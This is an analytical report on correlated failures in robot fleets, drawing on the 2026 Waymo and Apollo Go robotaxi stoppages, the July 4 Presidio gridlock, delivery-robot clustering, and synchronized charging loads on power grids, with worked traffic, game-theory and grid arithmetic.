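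Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there the context to cross dark junctions without contacting remote assistance, Jain told Frances Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. In the example, cutting requests from 10 an hour to two would bring the total to 1,600, well within what 20 people can answer. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and says it has improved its staffing for major incidents.

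The blackout marker is probably the more effective of these changes, but it would not reduce requests caused by floodwater, smoke or a citywide fault in mapping data, which could also raise every car's request rate at once. The alert could help more widely if Waymo extended it to other kinds of request, but it would have to lead to action quickly. In the example, most of the eventual queue forms within 15 minutes, whereas on 20 December Waymo's suspension came 55 minutes after the surge in requests.

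### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, stopped on main roads and elevated expressways in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police said the stoppage began at 20:57, TechNode (2026) reported. They confirmed that multiple cars had stopped, that no one was hurt and that preliminary findings pointed to a system malfunction.

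The number of cars that stopped is less certain. Reuters (2026) traces the common figure of at least 100 to a traffic police officer in a video, while Carscoops (2026) gives about 200. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan in late 2024. If the fleet had not grown since, between a tenth and a fifth of it stopped. The share of the cars on the road at that hour was probably larger.

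Lu Guanggu was in a robotaxi that stopped on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. He told Wang Zhen (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026) that his trip, which should have taken about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. He could open the doors, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. Videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped robotaxis from behind.

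Help was slow here too. iFeng Technology (2026) reported that one passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly, was disconnected each time, and phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Another got through on the emergency button within seconds. Calls from the hundred or so stranded cars may have overwhelmed the phone lines, although a fault in Apollo Go's own systems could also have affected the lines.

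The police gave only a preliminary finding on the cause, which was a system malfunction. Apollo Go blamed a "network issue" in an automated voice message about half an hour after Lu's car stopped, and its customer service told another passenger the same.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, inferred from the pattern of stops that the cars had probably lost communication with Apollo Go's central systems, since a fault in the driving software would be less likely to stop so many at once. Unnamed people in the industry told a Chinese news outlet that an unexpected event had probably triggered a safety self-check in the cars. A July commentary, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), combines these ideas and states as fact that a lost cloud connection triggered the automatic stop, but it cites no evidence.

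Carscoops, also citing an unnamed source, reported instead that Baidu's engineers had commanded the cars to stop immediately and collect data. Nobody has publicly confirmed this.

No official finding has settled what caused the stoppage. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in early April to publish the results of its investigation. FintecDaily (2026) reported on 5 September, in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆*, that Apollo Go still had not disclosed what went wrong or how it had fixed it. By then its cars had been back on the road in outlying districts of the city for about a month. Gioino (2026) describes a national freeze on new permits that followed the stoppage. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that the freeze had ended by July.

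The proposed causes would need different fixes. If cars stop when they lose a connection, designers could have them drive to the roadside first, using only their own sensors. If engineers stopped them by mistake, Baidu would need to limit how many cars one command can affect. But in each account the cars share a trigger, and an onboard safety layer would probably have allowed the stop, because there is little reason for it to block a command to stop.

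Communication trouble had stopped robotaxis before. In August 2023, about ten cars run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, stalled in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and caused a local traffic jam. Cruise blamed mobile networks congested by a large event. That same month, California approved Waymo's commercial service with no limit on fleet size, and San Francisco's transport and planning agencies asked for a rehearing, citing many incidents in which driverless cars had interfered with traffic.

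### When stopped cars cut a road completely

Years before either incident, physicists modelled what would happen if a hacker disabled many connected cars at once (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, *Collective behavior and emergent risks*, 2017).

The researchers simulated a straight, three-lane road one kilometre long, with its end joined to its start so that cars circulated continuously. Each car accelerates towards a preferred speed and slows when it comes within 58 metres of the car ahead, the distance it would travel in two seconds at 29 metres per second. It changes lanes when this helps it and its neighbours stay near their preferred speeds. Simulated human drivers take two seconds to respond, a figure the researchers estimated from recordings of real traffic. They assumed a response time of 0.1 seconds for autonomous cars.

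When all the cars worked, a road with only autonomous cars had a peak flow nearly 20% higher than one with only human drivers. The researchers then set the autonomous cars' speed to zero. When the stopped cars made up half the traffic, peak flow fell by nearly 60%, and nothing moved once the road held more than about 20 cars per kilometre of lane. Across a range of mixtures, flow dropped substantially when more than 10 to 20% of all cars were stopped.

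Traffic in the simulations tended either to keep moving at roughly the average speed or to stop entirely. This happens because drivers can pass a stopped car as long as another lane is open, but nobody gets through when stopped cars line up across every lane. Percolation theory, also used to study how water passes through porous rock, describes when such barriers form.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the effect. Divide each lane into cells of length $s$, the space that a stopped car makes unusable. If there are $\rho$ stopped cars per metre of lane, at random positions, a cell is blocked with probability $\rho s$. On a road of length $L$ with $\ell$ lanes, the probability that at least one row of cells is completely blocked is

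$$P = 1 - \left(1 - (\rho s)^{\ell}\right)^{L/s}.$$

Vivek and colleagues used an average $s$ of 8.5 metres for human-driven cars passing disabled ones. At that value, a kilometre of three-lane road has a 7% chance of being closed with 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, a 44% chance with 20, and an 86% chance with 30. A kilometre of two-lane road has a 57% chance with 10 per kilometre of lane. Their geometric calculation, which is more exact, closely matched how often traffic stopped in their simulations. It also matched a second traffic model with quite different rules.

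Security experts had proposed that a car should shut itself down if it detects an intruder in its systems, but they had considered only a single car. Vivek and colleagues point out that if every car had this defence, a widespread intrusion would stop them all in traffic. The protective stop would then cause the harm that their paper models. This problem applies well beyond hacking.

On a street grid, drivers can go round a closed block, so they can still cross town as long as some route stays open. In a large square grid where each block between two junctions is closed at random with the same probability, the critical probability is exactly one half, as Harry Kesten proved in 1980. Below it, the open streets still form a network that spans the grid, but above it they break into separate clusters and a driver can travel only a limited distance. The same physicists studied this kind of problem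 in a 2019 *Physical Review E* paper on stalled connected cars in Manhattan.

The number of stopped cars needed to close half the blocks depends mostly on street width. Suppose each block is 100 metres long and a stopped car makes 10 metres of its lane unusable. If the streets have a single lane, one stopped car closes a block, and an average of 0.67 stopped cars per block, or about 134 per square kilometre, closes half of them. If the streets have two lanes, closing half the blocks takes an average of 5.2 stopped cars per block, or more than 1,000 per square kilometre.

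Stops at junctions do more damage than stops along streets, because closing one junction cuts four blocks. In the same kind of grid, routes across town disappear when about 41% of the junctions are closed. Each square kilometre has 100 junctions, so if one car can close a junction, 41 cars stopped at separate junctions in each square kilometre have the same effect as 134 scattered along the streets.

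### Testing the model against the two cities

By this measure, neither fleet was large enough to split a city into disconnected parts. San Francisco covers about 120 square kilometres, and the blackout affected roughly a third of it. If all 829 Waymo cars had stopped there at once, each at a separate junction, there would have been about 21 per square kilometre, half the number in the calculation. Far fewer must have been stopped at once, and many of the city's streets have more than one lane.

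In Wuhan, traffic was still passing Lu's car, so the stopped robotaxis had not closed every lane there. A kilometre of three-lane road has a 7% chance of closing when there are 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane. To reach that density, the roughly 100 stopped cars would all have had to be on the same three-kilometre stretch in one direction, but they were spread over several major roads.

The assumptions of Vivek and colleagues fit Wuhan better than San Francisco:

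| Assumption in the 2017 model | San Francisco | Wuhan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cars stop at the same moment | No, the stops accumulated over hours | Roughly, from 20:57 |
| They stop at random positions | No, many stopped at dark junctions | Probably close to random along their routes |
| They stay where they are | Mostly not, as over 96% of stops ended with the car driving on | Some for up to about two hours |
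| The rest of the traffic works normally | No, signals were dark and streets already congested | Yes, as far as anyone has reported |
| The road is straight and has no junctions | No | Partly true of the elevated roads |

Yet both cities had serious jams. The model helps explain when a road closes completely, but a road becomes useless to an ambulance well before that. Suppose a three-lane road can carry 1,800 cars an hour in each lane, and 4,500 cars arrive each hour. One stopped car blocks a lane and reduces the road's capacity from 5,400 cars an hour to 3,600, so the queue behind it grows by 900 cars an hour and is more than two kilometres long after an hour. A hundred robotaxis stopped on different parts of a ring road could start many such queues without completely closing any stretch of it.

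On city streets, the queue behind a stopped robotaxi can itself block traffic. A single-lane block of 100 metres holds about 13 waiting cars. If a robotaxi stops at the front and five cars arrive each minute, the block fills in under three minutes, and the next driver may be stuck in the junction behind, stopping cross traffic as well. Vivek and colleagues distinguish this clogging, which develops over time, from the fixed barriers they study, so their threshold of 10 to 20% is a poor guide to how many stopped robotaxis a city can tolerate. The safe number is almost certainly lower, and it depends on how busy the roads are and which junctions the cars occupy.

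It is hard to say how much of San Francisco's congestion the robotaxis caused, because signals were out over a wide area, police were directing traffic by hand, and officials had advised residents to stay at home. One man told Fortune that he counted five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his flat and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them. Such accounts show that the cars made particular junctions worse. Measuring their effect on the whole city would require the time, place and duration of every stop, which Waymo has not published.

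The paper also recommends dividing the cars among separate communication networks. With ten networks, a hacker who broke into one could disable only a tenth of the cars. The same division might have limited the damage in Wuhan if the cause was a fault in a central system or a mistaken command. It would have done little in San Francisco, where the traffic signals were the trigger and each car could detect them independently. Splitting the remote assistance staff into ten separate teams might have made matters worse there, since a team with few requests could not help one with many.

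### Whether stopping was the right response

A few days after the Wuhan stoppage, Zhu Wei, a law professor in Beijing, defended the cars' behaviour in *从无人车临时停滞说起* (2026). He observes that people praise a human driver who stops in thick fog or at a failed signal to make sure the way is clear, but call it a malfunction when a driverless car does the same. He argues that the law should hold machines to a higher duty of care than people, because machines do not tire or lose concentration, and that they should respond to every uncertainty in the safest way. He treats San Francisco and Wuhan as examples of the same sound principle, and considers occasional stalls without injuries normal for a young technology.

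This is a reasonable rule for one car, because guessing wrong at a dark junction can kill someone, while waiting usually delays others only a little. Waymo reports 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse in San Francisco than human drivers have, and its caution may well contribute to that. But crash statistics do not include delays such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. Zhu also describes the Wuhan stoppage as brief, but for Lu it lasted nearly two hours.

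Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the San Francisco stoppage was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not cope with so many cars needing help at once. It did not look to him like a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

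Whether a car should wait for confirmation depends on how long the answer will take, which Koopman's explanation accounts for and Zhu's does not. An extra check is worth a 30-second wait at a dark junction. If the wait is 14 minutes and traffic is backing up into the next junction, it may be safer to treat the signal as a four-way stop and cross with care, as Waymo's cars did thousands of times that day. Waymo could measure the length of the queue for help, which a car's sensors cannot do, and could have changed the instructions for all its cars or taken them off the road.

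Koopman's phrase separates the cars from their management too cleanly. The requests for confirmation came from the cars' software, and one of Waymo's main repairs was to change how the cars behave in a blackout. Smith also sees the stop itself as part of the problem. He has argued for years that the engineering standard for automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In his view, if a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, it arguably shouldn't qualify as highly automated, because it still depends on a person to resolve the situation.

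In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) asks whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. A test of one car with an assistant ready to answer cannot establish this for a fleet, because in a large emergency the assistant may be busy with hundreds of other cars.

An earthquake, which Koopman raised with Fortune, would be a harder case. It could knock out traffic signals, as happened in San Francisco, and cut the cars' connections at the same time. Waymo's new blackout marker might then not reach the cars that needed it, and even a full staff of remote assistants could not help them.

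## How robots converge on one place

In San Francisco and Wuhan, robotaxis blocked roads by stopping. Robots that keep moving can also block roads if too many head for one place. Each can stay below its speed limit and keep its distance from the others, so its onboard safety layer never intervenes.

Robots may converge because they plan with the same map, which makes one route look best to all of them. They may also converge because a dispatcher sends them all to a place where demand has surged, or because a shared error sends them all on the same detour.

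### One map and one best route

Navigation software scores each stretch of road, usually by expected travel time, and chooses the route with the lowest total. Suppose two roads lead to a stadium, one taking 600 seconds and the other 601. Human drivers misjudge travel times by far more than a second and have different habits, so they split roughly evenly between the two. A hundred robots with the same map all take the first road.

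In 2021, residents at the dead end of San Francisco's 15th Avenue told the television station KPIX that up to 50 Waymo cars a day drove in, turned round and left. Waymo said the cars were obeying the city's limits on through traffic on a nearby street. Each car was following the law, but they all ended up at the same dead end because they were following the same rule.

Traffic data can spread robots out, but only if it is up to date. Suppose 100 warehouse robots deliver loads to two identical docks, each of which unloads one robot a minute. All the robots use the same outdated reading of the queues, which shows a slightly shorter queue at dock A. All 100 go there, and the last one waits about 100 minutes while dock B stands idle. When the robots return with their next loads, the reading still shows the long queue at A, so they all go to B.

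If each robot tosses a coin instead, about 50 go to each dock, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = 5.$$

The robots do much better by ignoring the reading than by all following it. When they ignore it, more than 60 robots arrive at the same dock only about 3.5% of the time. On average, the busier dock gets 54 robots and finishes in 54 minutes, close to the 50 minutes of a perfect split.

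A fleet manager could also use the reading but respond to it less strongly. Let $D_t$ be the number of robots at A minus the number at B in round $t$. In each round, the fleet manager moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap it last measured from the busier dock to the other. Each robot that moves narrows the gap by two, so

$$D_{t+1} = D_t - 2\alpha D_{t-\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the age of the reading in rounds. With a current reading, $\alpha = \tfrac12$ evens out the docks in one step. If the reading is one round old, the same $\alpha$ produces gaps of 100, 0, −100, −100, 0 and 100, and the cycle repeats for ever. The fleet settles only if $\alpha$ is below one half, and an $\alpha$ of one eighth closes the gap without overshooting. Older data calls for a gentler response, which is awkward in an emergency, when an operator wants to redirect everyone quickly.

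### Congestion games

Game theorists call this kind of problem a congestion game. Each player chooses a resource, such as a road or a dock, and the cost of using it depends on how many others choose it too. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every such game has at least one stable arrangement, in which no player can do better by switching alone. His proof uses a quantity called a potential,

$$\Phi = \sum_r \sum_{k=1}^{n_r} c_r(k),$$

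where $n_r$ is the number of players using resource $r$ and $c_r(k)$ is the cost to each of them when $k$ use it. When one player switches to a cheaper resource, $\Phi$ falls by exactly the amount that player saves. It cannot fall for ever, so players who switch one at a time eventually reach a stable arrangement.

In the dock example, let a robot's cost be the number of robots at its dock. $\Phi$ is 5,050 when all 100 robots are at A and 2,550 when 50 are at each dock. If one robot leaves A for the empty dock, its cost falls from 100 to 1 and $\Phi$ falls by 99. But if all 100 move at once, each expecting a cost of 1, $\Phi$ stays at 5,050. Robots that share a reading may all switch at once like this, which Rosenthal's argument does not cover because its players switch one at a time.

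Even a stable arrangement can be wasteful. Suppose a ring road always takes 60 minutes, and a shortcut takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of cars that use it. The shortcut is never slower, so every selfish driver takes it and every journey takes 60 minutes. If half the cars took the ring road, the average journey would take 45 minutes. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that when delays grow linearly with traffic, selfish routing makes the average journey at most a third longer than the best possible, and this example reaches that limit.

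A robotaxi company could in principle do better than selfish drivers, because its fleet manager can send half the cars by the ring road. But those passengers would travel for an hour while the others took 30 minutes, and a company that competes on journey times may not want that. The limit of a third also applies only to stable arrangements, so it does not cover a fleet that keeps switching back and forth between two roads.

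### A dispatcher and a burst of demand

Robots with different routes can still converge if their customers all want to be in one place. In 2025, Riley Walz, a San Francisco software engineer, organised a prank in which, by his account, about 50 people ordered Waymo cars to a long dead-end street at the same time. Nobody got in, and the cars left after about ten minutes. Waymo charged a small no-show fee and stopped offering rides within two blocks of the street until the next morning. Walz compared the prank to a denial-of-service attack, in which many computers overload a website with requests that each look ordinary.

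Each order was normal by itself, but together they sent dozens of cars to a street with one way out.

A crowd leaving an event can also draw many robots to one place without meaning to. If 100,000 people leave a show and 2% of them order robotaxis, two people to a car, they need 1,000 cars. A pick-up zone with ten spaces, where each car takes two minutes to load, can handle 300 cars an hour, so loading them all takes three hours and 20 minutes. If the dispatcher sends every car in the first hour, nobody gets home sooner, and at the end of that hour 700 cars are still waiting on the roads that loaded cars need to get out.

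### The fireworks jam of 4 July 2026

San Francisco had a crowd of about this size on 4 July 2026, when it launched fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge. A spokesperson for the mayor told KQED that more than 100,000 people came to the north of the city (*SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown*, 2026). The mayor had encouraged them to walk, cycle, take public transport or use ride-hailing services. ABC7 San Francisco's *Half-mile bus lines, crippling gridlock* (2026) reported that public transport could not carry the 41,000 additional riders.

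The bridge was closed, and many of the visitors needed to leave through the Presidio, a park beside it with few ways out. Officials had designated places along the Presidio for ride-hailing cars to pick up and drop off passengers, according to Underscore SF's *SF's fleet of self-driving cars prove their biggest ops are fireworks* (2026). Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures added to the congestion (*Take me Waymo, I'm home*).

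Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that Waymo's cars were having trouble with the traffic and crowds even before the show began. By the end, he wrote, cars had stopped in traffic lanes and blocked important streets, and public shuttle buses could not get through (quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*, 2026). *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a long line of stalled Waymo cars blocked Edie Road, which leads to one of the Presidio's roundabouts. Some people spent more than three hours stuck behind Waymo cars, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo has nearly 4,000 cars on the road*.

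Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, worries about driverless cars blocking the road. He told KQED that the cars sometimes travel in a line, and that if the first can't handle a situation, the rest stop too. Cars with the same map and destination are likely to form such lines.

ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that many people in the area also lost mobile phone service. Some cars may therefore have been unable to reach remote assistance. Moving the cars by hand may have been difficult too. In his letter, Lurie mentioned reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff did not work as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

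Some cars ran out of charge while they idled, and crews had to tow them. Suppose a robotaxi has a 90-kilowatt-hour battery and draws 3 kilowatts at a standstill for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. Three hours in a jam would use only a tenth of a full battery, so the cars that ran flat had probably arrived with little charge. Waymo's fleet manager could have kept such cars away from the event. A car with a flat battery can't leave when the traffic clears, and the tow truck has to get through the same traffic to reach it.

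#### How many cars were stuck

Published counts of affected cars range from about a dozen to dozens, and they do not all measure the same thing. *Waymo robotaxis disabled and towed during San Francisco's July 4 gridlock* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that over a dozen cars were seemingly disabled on Presidio streets. A witness who filmed the traffic told ABC7 San Francisco that he saw about 20 get stuck. KQED published an attendee's photograph with a caption describing more than 30 stuck in the event's only parking area, where they blocked parking for hours. KQED's figure of "dozens" blocking traffic comes from social media posts. Waymo mentioned only "several" cars and declined to give a number.

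These figures are compatible, because a car stuck in traffic isn't necessarily disabled and nobody could see the whole area at once. If the caption is right, at least 30 cars were stuck. If the dozen or so disabled cars on the streets were separate from those in the parking area, the total was more than 40. But the counts may overlap or miss some cars, so "dozens" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

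Even 45 cars would be less than 4% of the more than 1,200 that Waymo had in the San Francisco area by September. The December blackout affected a much larger share of the fleet, spread over about a third of the city. In July, a few dozen cars caused trouble because they were in a small area with few exits.

#### How much of the jam was Waymo's doing

The robotaxis probably made the jam longer and worse but did not cause it on their own. Barmann reports that Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars only one part of a "stew of bad things", though he wants the state to consider banning Waymo's cars during major events. Viktoriya Wise, who directs the transport agency's streets division, told KQED that the transport system could not handle so many people.

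Uber put more of the blame on Waymo. In an email to the supervisors, its head of local policy argued that a few obstructions can affect a whole network when there are few ways in and out. By Uber's figures, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or slower at 9 p.m., twice the share on the Saturday of the previous year's Fleet Week, a festival with an air show over the same waterfront. Uber competes with Waymo, and its figures measure how bad the traffic was without identifying who caused it. But Uber's point about obstructions fits what happened on Edie Road.

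For Fleet Week in October 2026, the city kept Waymo and its competitor Zoox out of the Presidio and large parts of the waterfront. Wise said the decision was based on lessons from July, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*. Barmann (2026) reported in *Tuesday Morning Topline* that Waymo could not pick up or drop off passengers north of Lombard Street in the Marina district. Such a boundary protects the most crowded streets, but cars may converge just outside it because people who want a robotaxi will walk to the nearest street where one can stop. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping driverless cars away from big events could work for a while but not permanently, because people such as hospital staff still have to get to work.

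### One error and the same detour

A woman out running in Chicago filmed a cluster of delivery robots blocking the pavement on Monday 31 August 2026 (date from ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Coco, the food delivery company that owned the robots, blamed a "sidewalk deployment error". It told ABC7 Chicago that several of its robots had rerouted simultaneously as they left their station to start the day (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). The company said it cleared the robots within minutes, corrected the routing and added safeguards. It did not give the number of robots or explain the error further.

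The harm was small, but even two robots could block a pavement for wheelchair users. A wheelchair needs about 0.9 metres. If a pavement is 2 metres wide and each robot is 60 centimetres wide, one robot leaves 1.4 metres free, but two side by side leave only 0.8 metres. The robots in Chicago were already close together when they changed route because they were leaving the same station at the same time. Staggering their departures might have made them pass one at a time instead of in a group.

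Earlier in the year, a Coco robot and a Serve Robotics robot each crashed into a bus shelter in the city, but each crash involved only one robot, so neither was a fleet hazard.

A shared error is more dangerous when it makes a hazardous road look like a good route. In December 2017, the Skirball Fire burned beside the 405 freeway in Los Angeles. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps because the apps were steering them onto emptier streets in neighbourhoods that were on fire. Software that ranks routes only by travel time can favour an evacuated street because it has little traffic.

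The police warning is evidence that a shared cost estimate can fail in this way, but it does not show how many drivers took the suggested routes. Drivers who smelled smoke could also turn round, whereas a driverless car might be slower to recognise the danger. On 4 July 2026, at least two Waymo cars drove over lit fireworks and one caught fire, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026).

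### Whether different software would help

*Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes* (Feldman, Dant and Lutters, 2018) argues that a fleet should contain different kinds of robot so that they do not all make the same mistake. According to the paper, a group behaves more like a single agent when its members are similar, densely connected and strongly influenced by one another. Agents that ignore each other explore widely, which is risky for each agent but useful to the group. Agents that respond loosely to a few neighbours form a flock, which can still change direction. Identical agents with tight connections can stampede because they respond more to each other than to their surroundings.

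The 100 robots at the docks fit this description well because they all follow the same rule, receive the same reading and respond fully to it.

The paper illustrates its argument with an invented wildfire near the same Los Angeles freeway. Police close the freeway, and thousands of identical driverless cars take the same detour through burning neighbourhoods that are not yet marked on their maps. The cars' sensors do not recognise the flames, so they keep coming until the wrecks block the road. In a second version, one of the first cars is a different, badly made model that breaks down in the middle of the road. The routing software then sends the cars behind it another way, which saves hundreds of lives.

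The story makes the mechanism clear, but the rescue depends on luck. A car that breaks down is just as likely to block the only road out of a fire, and in the Presidio, cars with flat batteries kept other people from leaving. The paper has no measurements of vehicles and relies on the researchers' simulations of how groups form opinions, in which a few agents unlike the rest could slow or divert a stampede.

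Robots running the same software can sometimes spread out by choosing at random. At the docks, identical robots that toss a coin split almost evenly, and random numbers are easy to generate. Randomness works when there are several acceptable choices. If the map wrongly shows a burning street as the only way out, every robot will take it, and the fleet needs a separate source of information. Different makes of car would not provide one if they all used the same map supplier. The warning in Los Angeles was about navigation apps in general, which suggests that separately written programs can fail together when they all treat an empty street as a fast one.

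Deliberately running different software on different robots also changes the pattern of failures. Suppose each version has a 1% chance per year of an error that sends every robot running it to the wrong place. If a fleet of 100 robots runs one version, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 go there. With five independent versions, each on 20 robots, the chance of at least one error rises to 4.9%, but each error sends only 20 robots. This split removes almost all the danger if the place can safely hold 30 robots, but it makes harmful incidents nearly five times as frequent if a single robot in the wrong place is enough to hurt someone.

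The versions may not be independent, though, because programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more than if the failures had been independent.

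Extra versions also have drawbacks for safety. A company has to write, test and repair each one, and each gathers less experience on the road. If a fault appears once in 10 million kilometres and the fleet drives that far every month, the fault will typically appear in about a month when every vehicle runs the same version. If five versions share that distance equally, a fault in one of them takes about five months to appear. Feldman and colleagues accept lower efficiency in exchange for resilience, and suggest laws similar to antitrust rules that would require a minimum number of independent systems in uses such as transport. Such a law could also keep a less safe system on the road, such as the model in their story that saves everyone but is notorious for hitting pedestrians.

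Different software would probably not have changed the demand much on 4 July. Uber's cars had human drivers, who vary far more than any mixed fleet of robots, but two thirds of the Uber cars in the Presidio were barely moving at 9 p.m. Uber's app assigns passengers to drivers much as Waymo's dispatcher assigns them to cars, and Uber's passengers wanted to use the same few roads. One bus passenger told KQED that drivers who broke the rules to get ahead made the traffic worse. When people want more cars in a place than its roads can carry, an operator has to send fewer cars or send them later, whatever software the cars run.

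## Simultaneous demand on power and communication networks

Robots parked in separate bays, or in separate cities, can overload a shared power or communication network if they all draw electricity or send radio messages in the same minute. The best evidence comes from solar panels, home car chargers and mobile phone networks. Little of it involves robots, but the same arithmetic applies to any devices that respond to a common trigger.

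### Why a grid needs balance every second

A power grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so generators have to produce what customers use at every moment. The first buffer is the rotation of the generators themselves. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of that rotation, the machines slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value, which is 50 hertz in Europe. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. In the first few seconds it changes at a rate of

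$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0}{2H}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{supply}} - P_{\text{demand}}}{S},$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $S$ is the combined power rating of the spinning machines, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which they could deliver that power from their rotation alone.

*Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concerns a single grid that stretches from Portugal to Turkey and supplies between 220 and 440 gigawatts. If the grid's machines are rated at 220 gigawatts in total and their inertia constant $H$ is 5 seconds, losing 3 gigawatts of generation lowers the frequency by about 0.07 hertz per second. The operators keep enough fast reserve to cope with a sudden imbalance of 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of two nuclear reactors that could fail together because they share a connection.

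One robot fleet is far too small to destabilize such a grid. About 270,000 robots, each drawing 11 kilowatts (a common rating for car chargers), would have to start charging together to use up the reserve. But a fleet can overload a warehouse's transformer, the cable that feeds a district or the grid of an island. On a 50-megawatt island grid with the same $H$, 1,000 of these robots starting to charge at once would lower the frequency by 1.1 hertz per second.

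### How robots come to charge together

The simplest common trigger is the end of a shift. If a warehouse stops work at 10 p.m., its robots reach their chargers within minutes of each other. A cheap electricity tariff has the same effect across companies. If a supplier's price drops at 11:30 p.m., two rival operators that buy from it both have a reason to start charging then, even if they share no software.

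In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) studied this effect with privately owned cars. They recorded charging at 96 homes, where software scheduled it for the cheapest hours, typically between 11:30 p.m. and 5:30 a.m. They then used the data to simulate local networks with 120 and 205 homes. When few homes had electric cars, the charging spread through the night and did little harm. Once about 20% had them, a new peak formed around 1 a.m., and beyond 30% it exceeded the evening peak that engineers normally design for. In the most extreme cases, the night peak was between 2.4 and 4 times the evening one. The cars' distance from the transformer made almost no difference, because the problem came from many cars charging at the same time.

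The charging data were real, but the crowded networks were simulated. A robot depot could be a harder case than any of these neighbourhoods, because nearly all the load on its grid connection may come from vehicles that follow the same schedule.

Power cuts synchronise charging too. Suppose 1,000 robots each work for nine hours and then charge for one, at staggered times. Normally about 100 are charging, and they draw 1.1 megawatts. During a two-hour cut, those 100 stay on their chargers and another 200 finish work and plug in. When the power returns, all 300 start charging at once and draw 3.3 megawatts. The surge lasts longer if the robots' batteries are emptier than usual, like those of the robotaxis that ran out of charge in San Francisco's July jam.

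### A thousand robots on one connection

In the extreme case, all the robots in a fleet of a thousand begin charging at 11 kilowatts in the same second, and demand rises by 11 megawatts in one step. If each robot first waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, about 100 start in each minute, and demand rises by about 1.1 megawatts a minute instead. The number that start in any given minute varies by chance, but will usually be between 80 and 120.

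The delay does nothing for the peak if charging takes hours. With $N$ robots that each draw power $p$ for a time $L$, and start times spread evenly over a period $D$, the peak is on average

$$P_{\max} = N p \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{L}{D}\right).$$

If each robot needs 33 kilowatt-hours, it charges for three hours. After ten minutes all 1,000 are charging, and the site draws 11 megawatts for the next two hours and 50 minutes. To halve the peak with random delays alone, the operator would have to spread the starts over six hours, and the last robots would finish nine hours after the shift ends.

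So the peak needs a separate cap. If the connection can carry 4 megawatts, at most 363 robots can charge at full power at once, and delivering the fleet's 33 megawatt-hours takes at least 8.25 hours. An operator whose next shift starts in six hours needs a bigger connection or a schedule in which the robots stop work at different times. The delay is still necessary with a cap, because 363 robots that start together add 4 megawatts in one step.

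Random delays can fail when robots restart together after a power cut. Computers usually calculate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If every robot takes its seed from the clock when it restarts, robots that restart in the same second may all calculate the same delay. Mixing each robot's serial number into the seed prevents this.

### The German solar panels that shared a cut-off

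Germany's solar panels are the clearest precedent for a dangerous common trigger on a power grid. A solar panel feeds the grid through an inverter, which converts its direct current to alternating current and disconnects the panel when it detects a problem. Michael Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, traces the danger to requirements from 2005 and 2006 that every generator on the low-voltage network switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz.

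Cut-offs of this kind protect people nearby. If a fault separates a street from the main grid on a sunny day, the street's solar panels can keep the wires live and endanger anyone repairing them. The frequency on an isolated street soon drifts, so inverters can treat an unusual frequency as a sign that they have lost the main grid.

Solar power was negligible when the rule began. By mid-2012, Germany had about 31 gigawatts of it, around 70% on the low-voltage network. An inverter that measured 50.2 hertz could not tell whether it was on a street cut off from the grid or on a continental grid with a slight surplus of power. According to the German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services*, about 9 gigawatts could have switched off abruptly in sunny weather, three times what the European reserve could replace. Döring puts the worst case at 14 gigawatts, which may be higher partly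 because Germans had installed more panels by the time he wrote.

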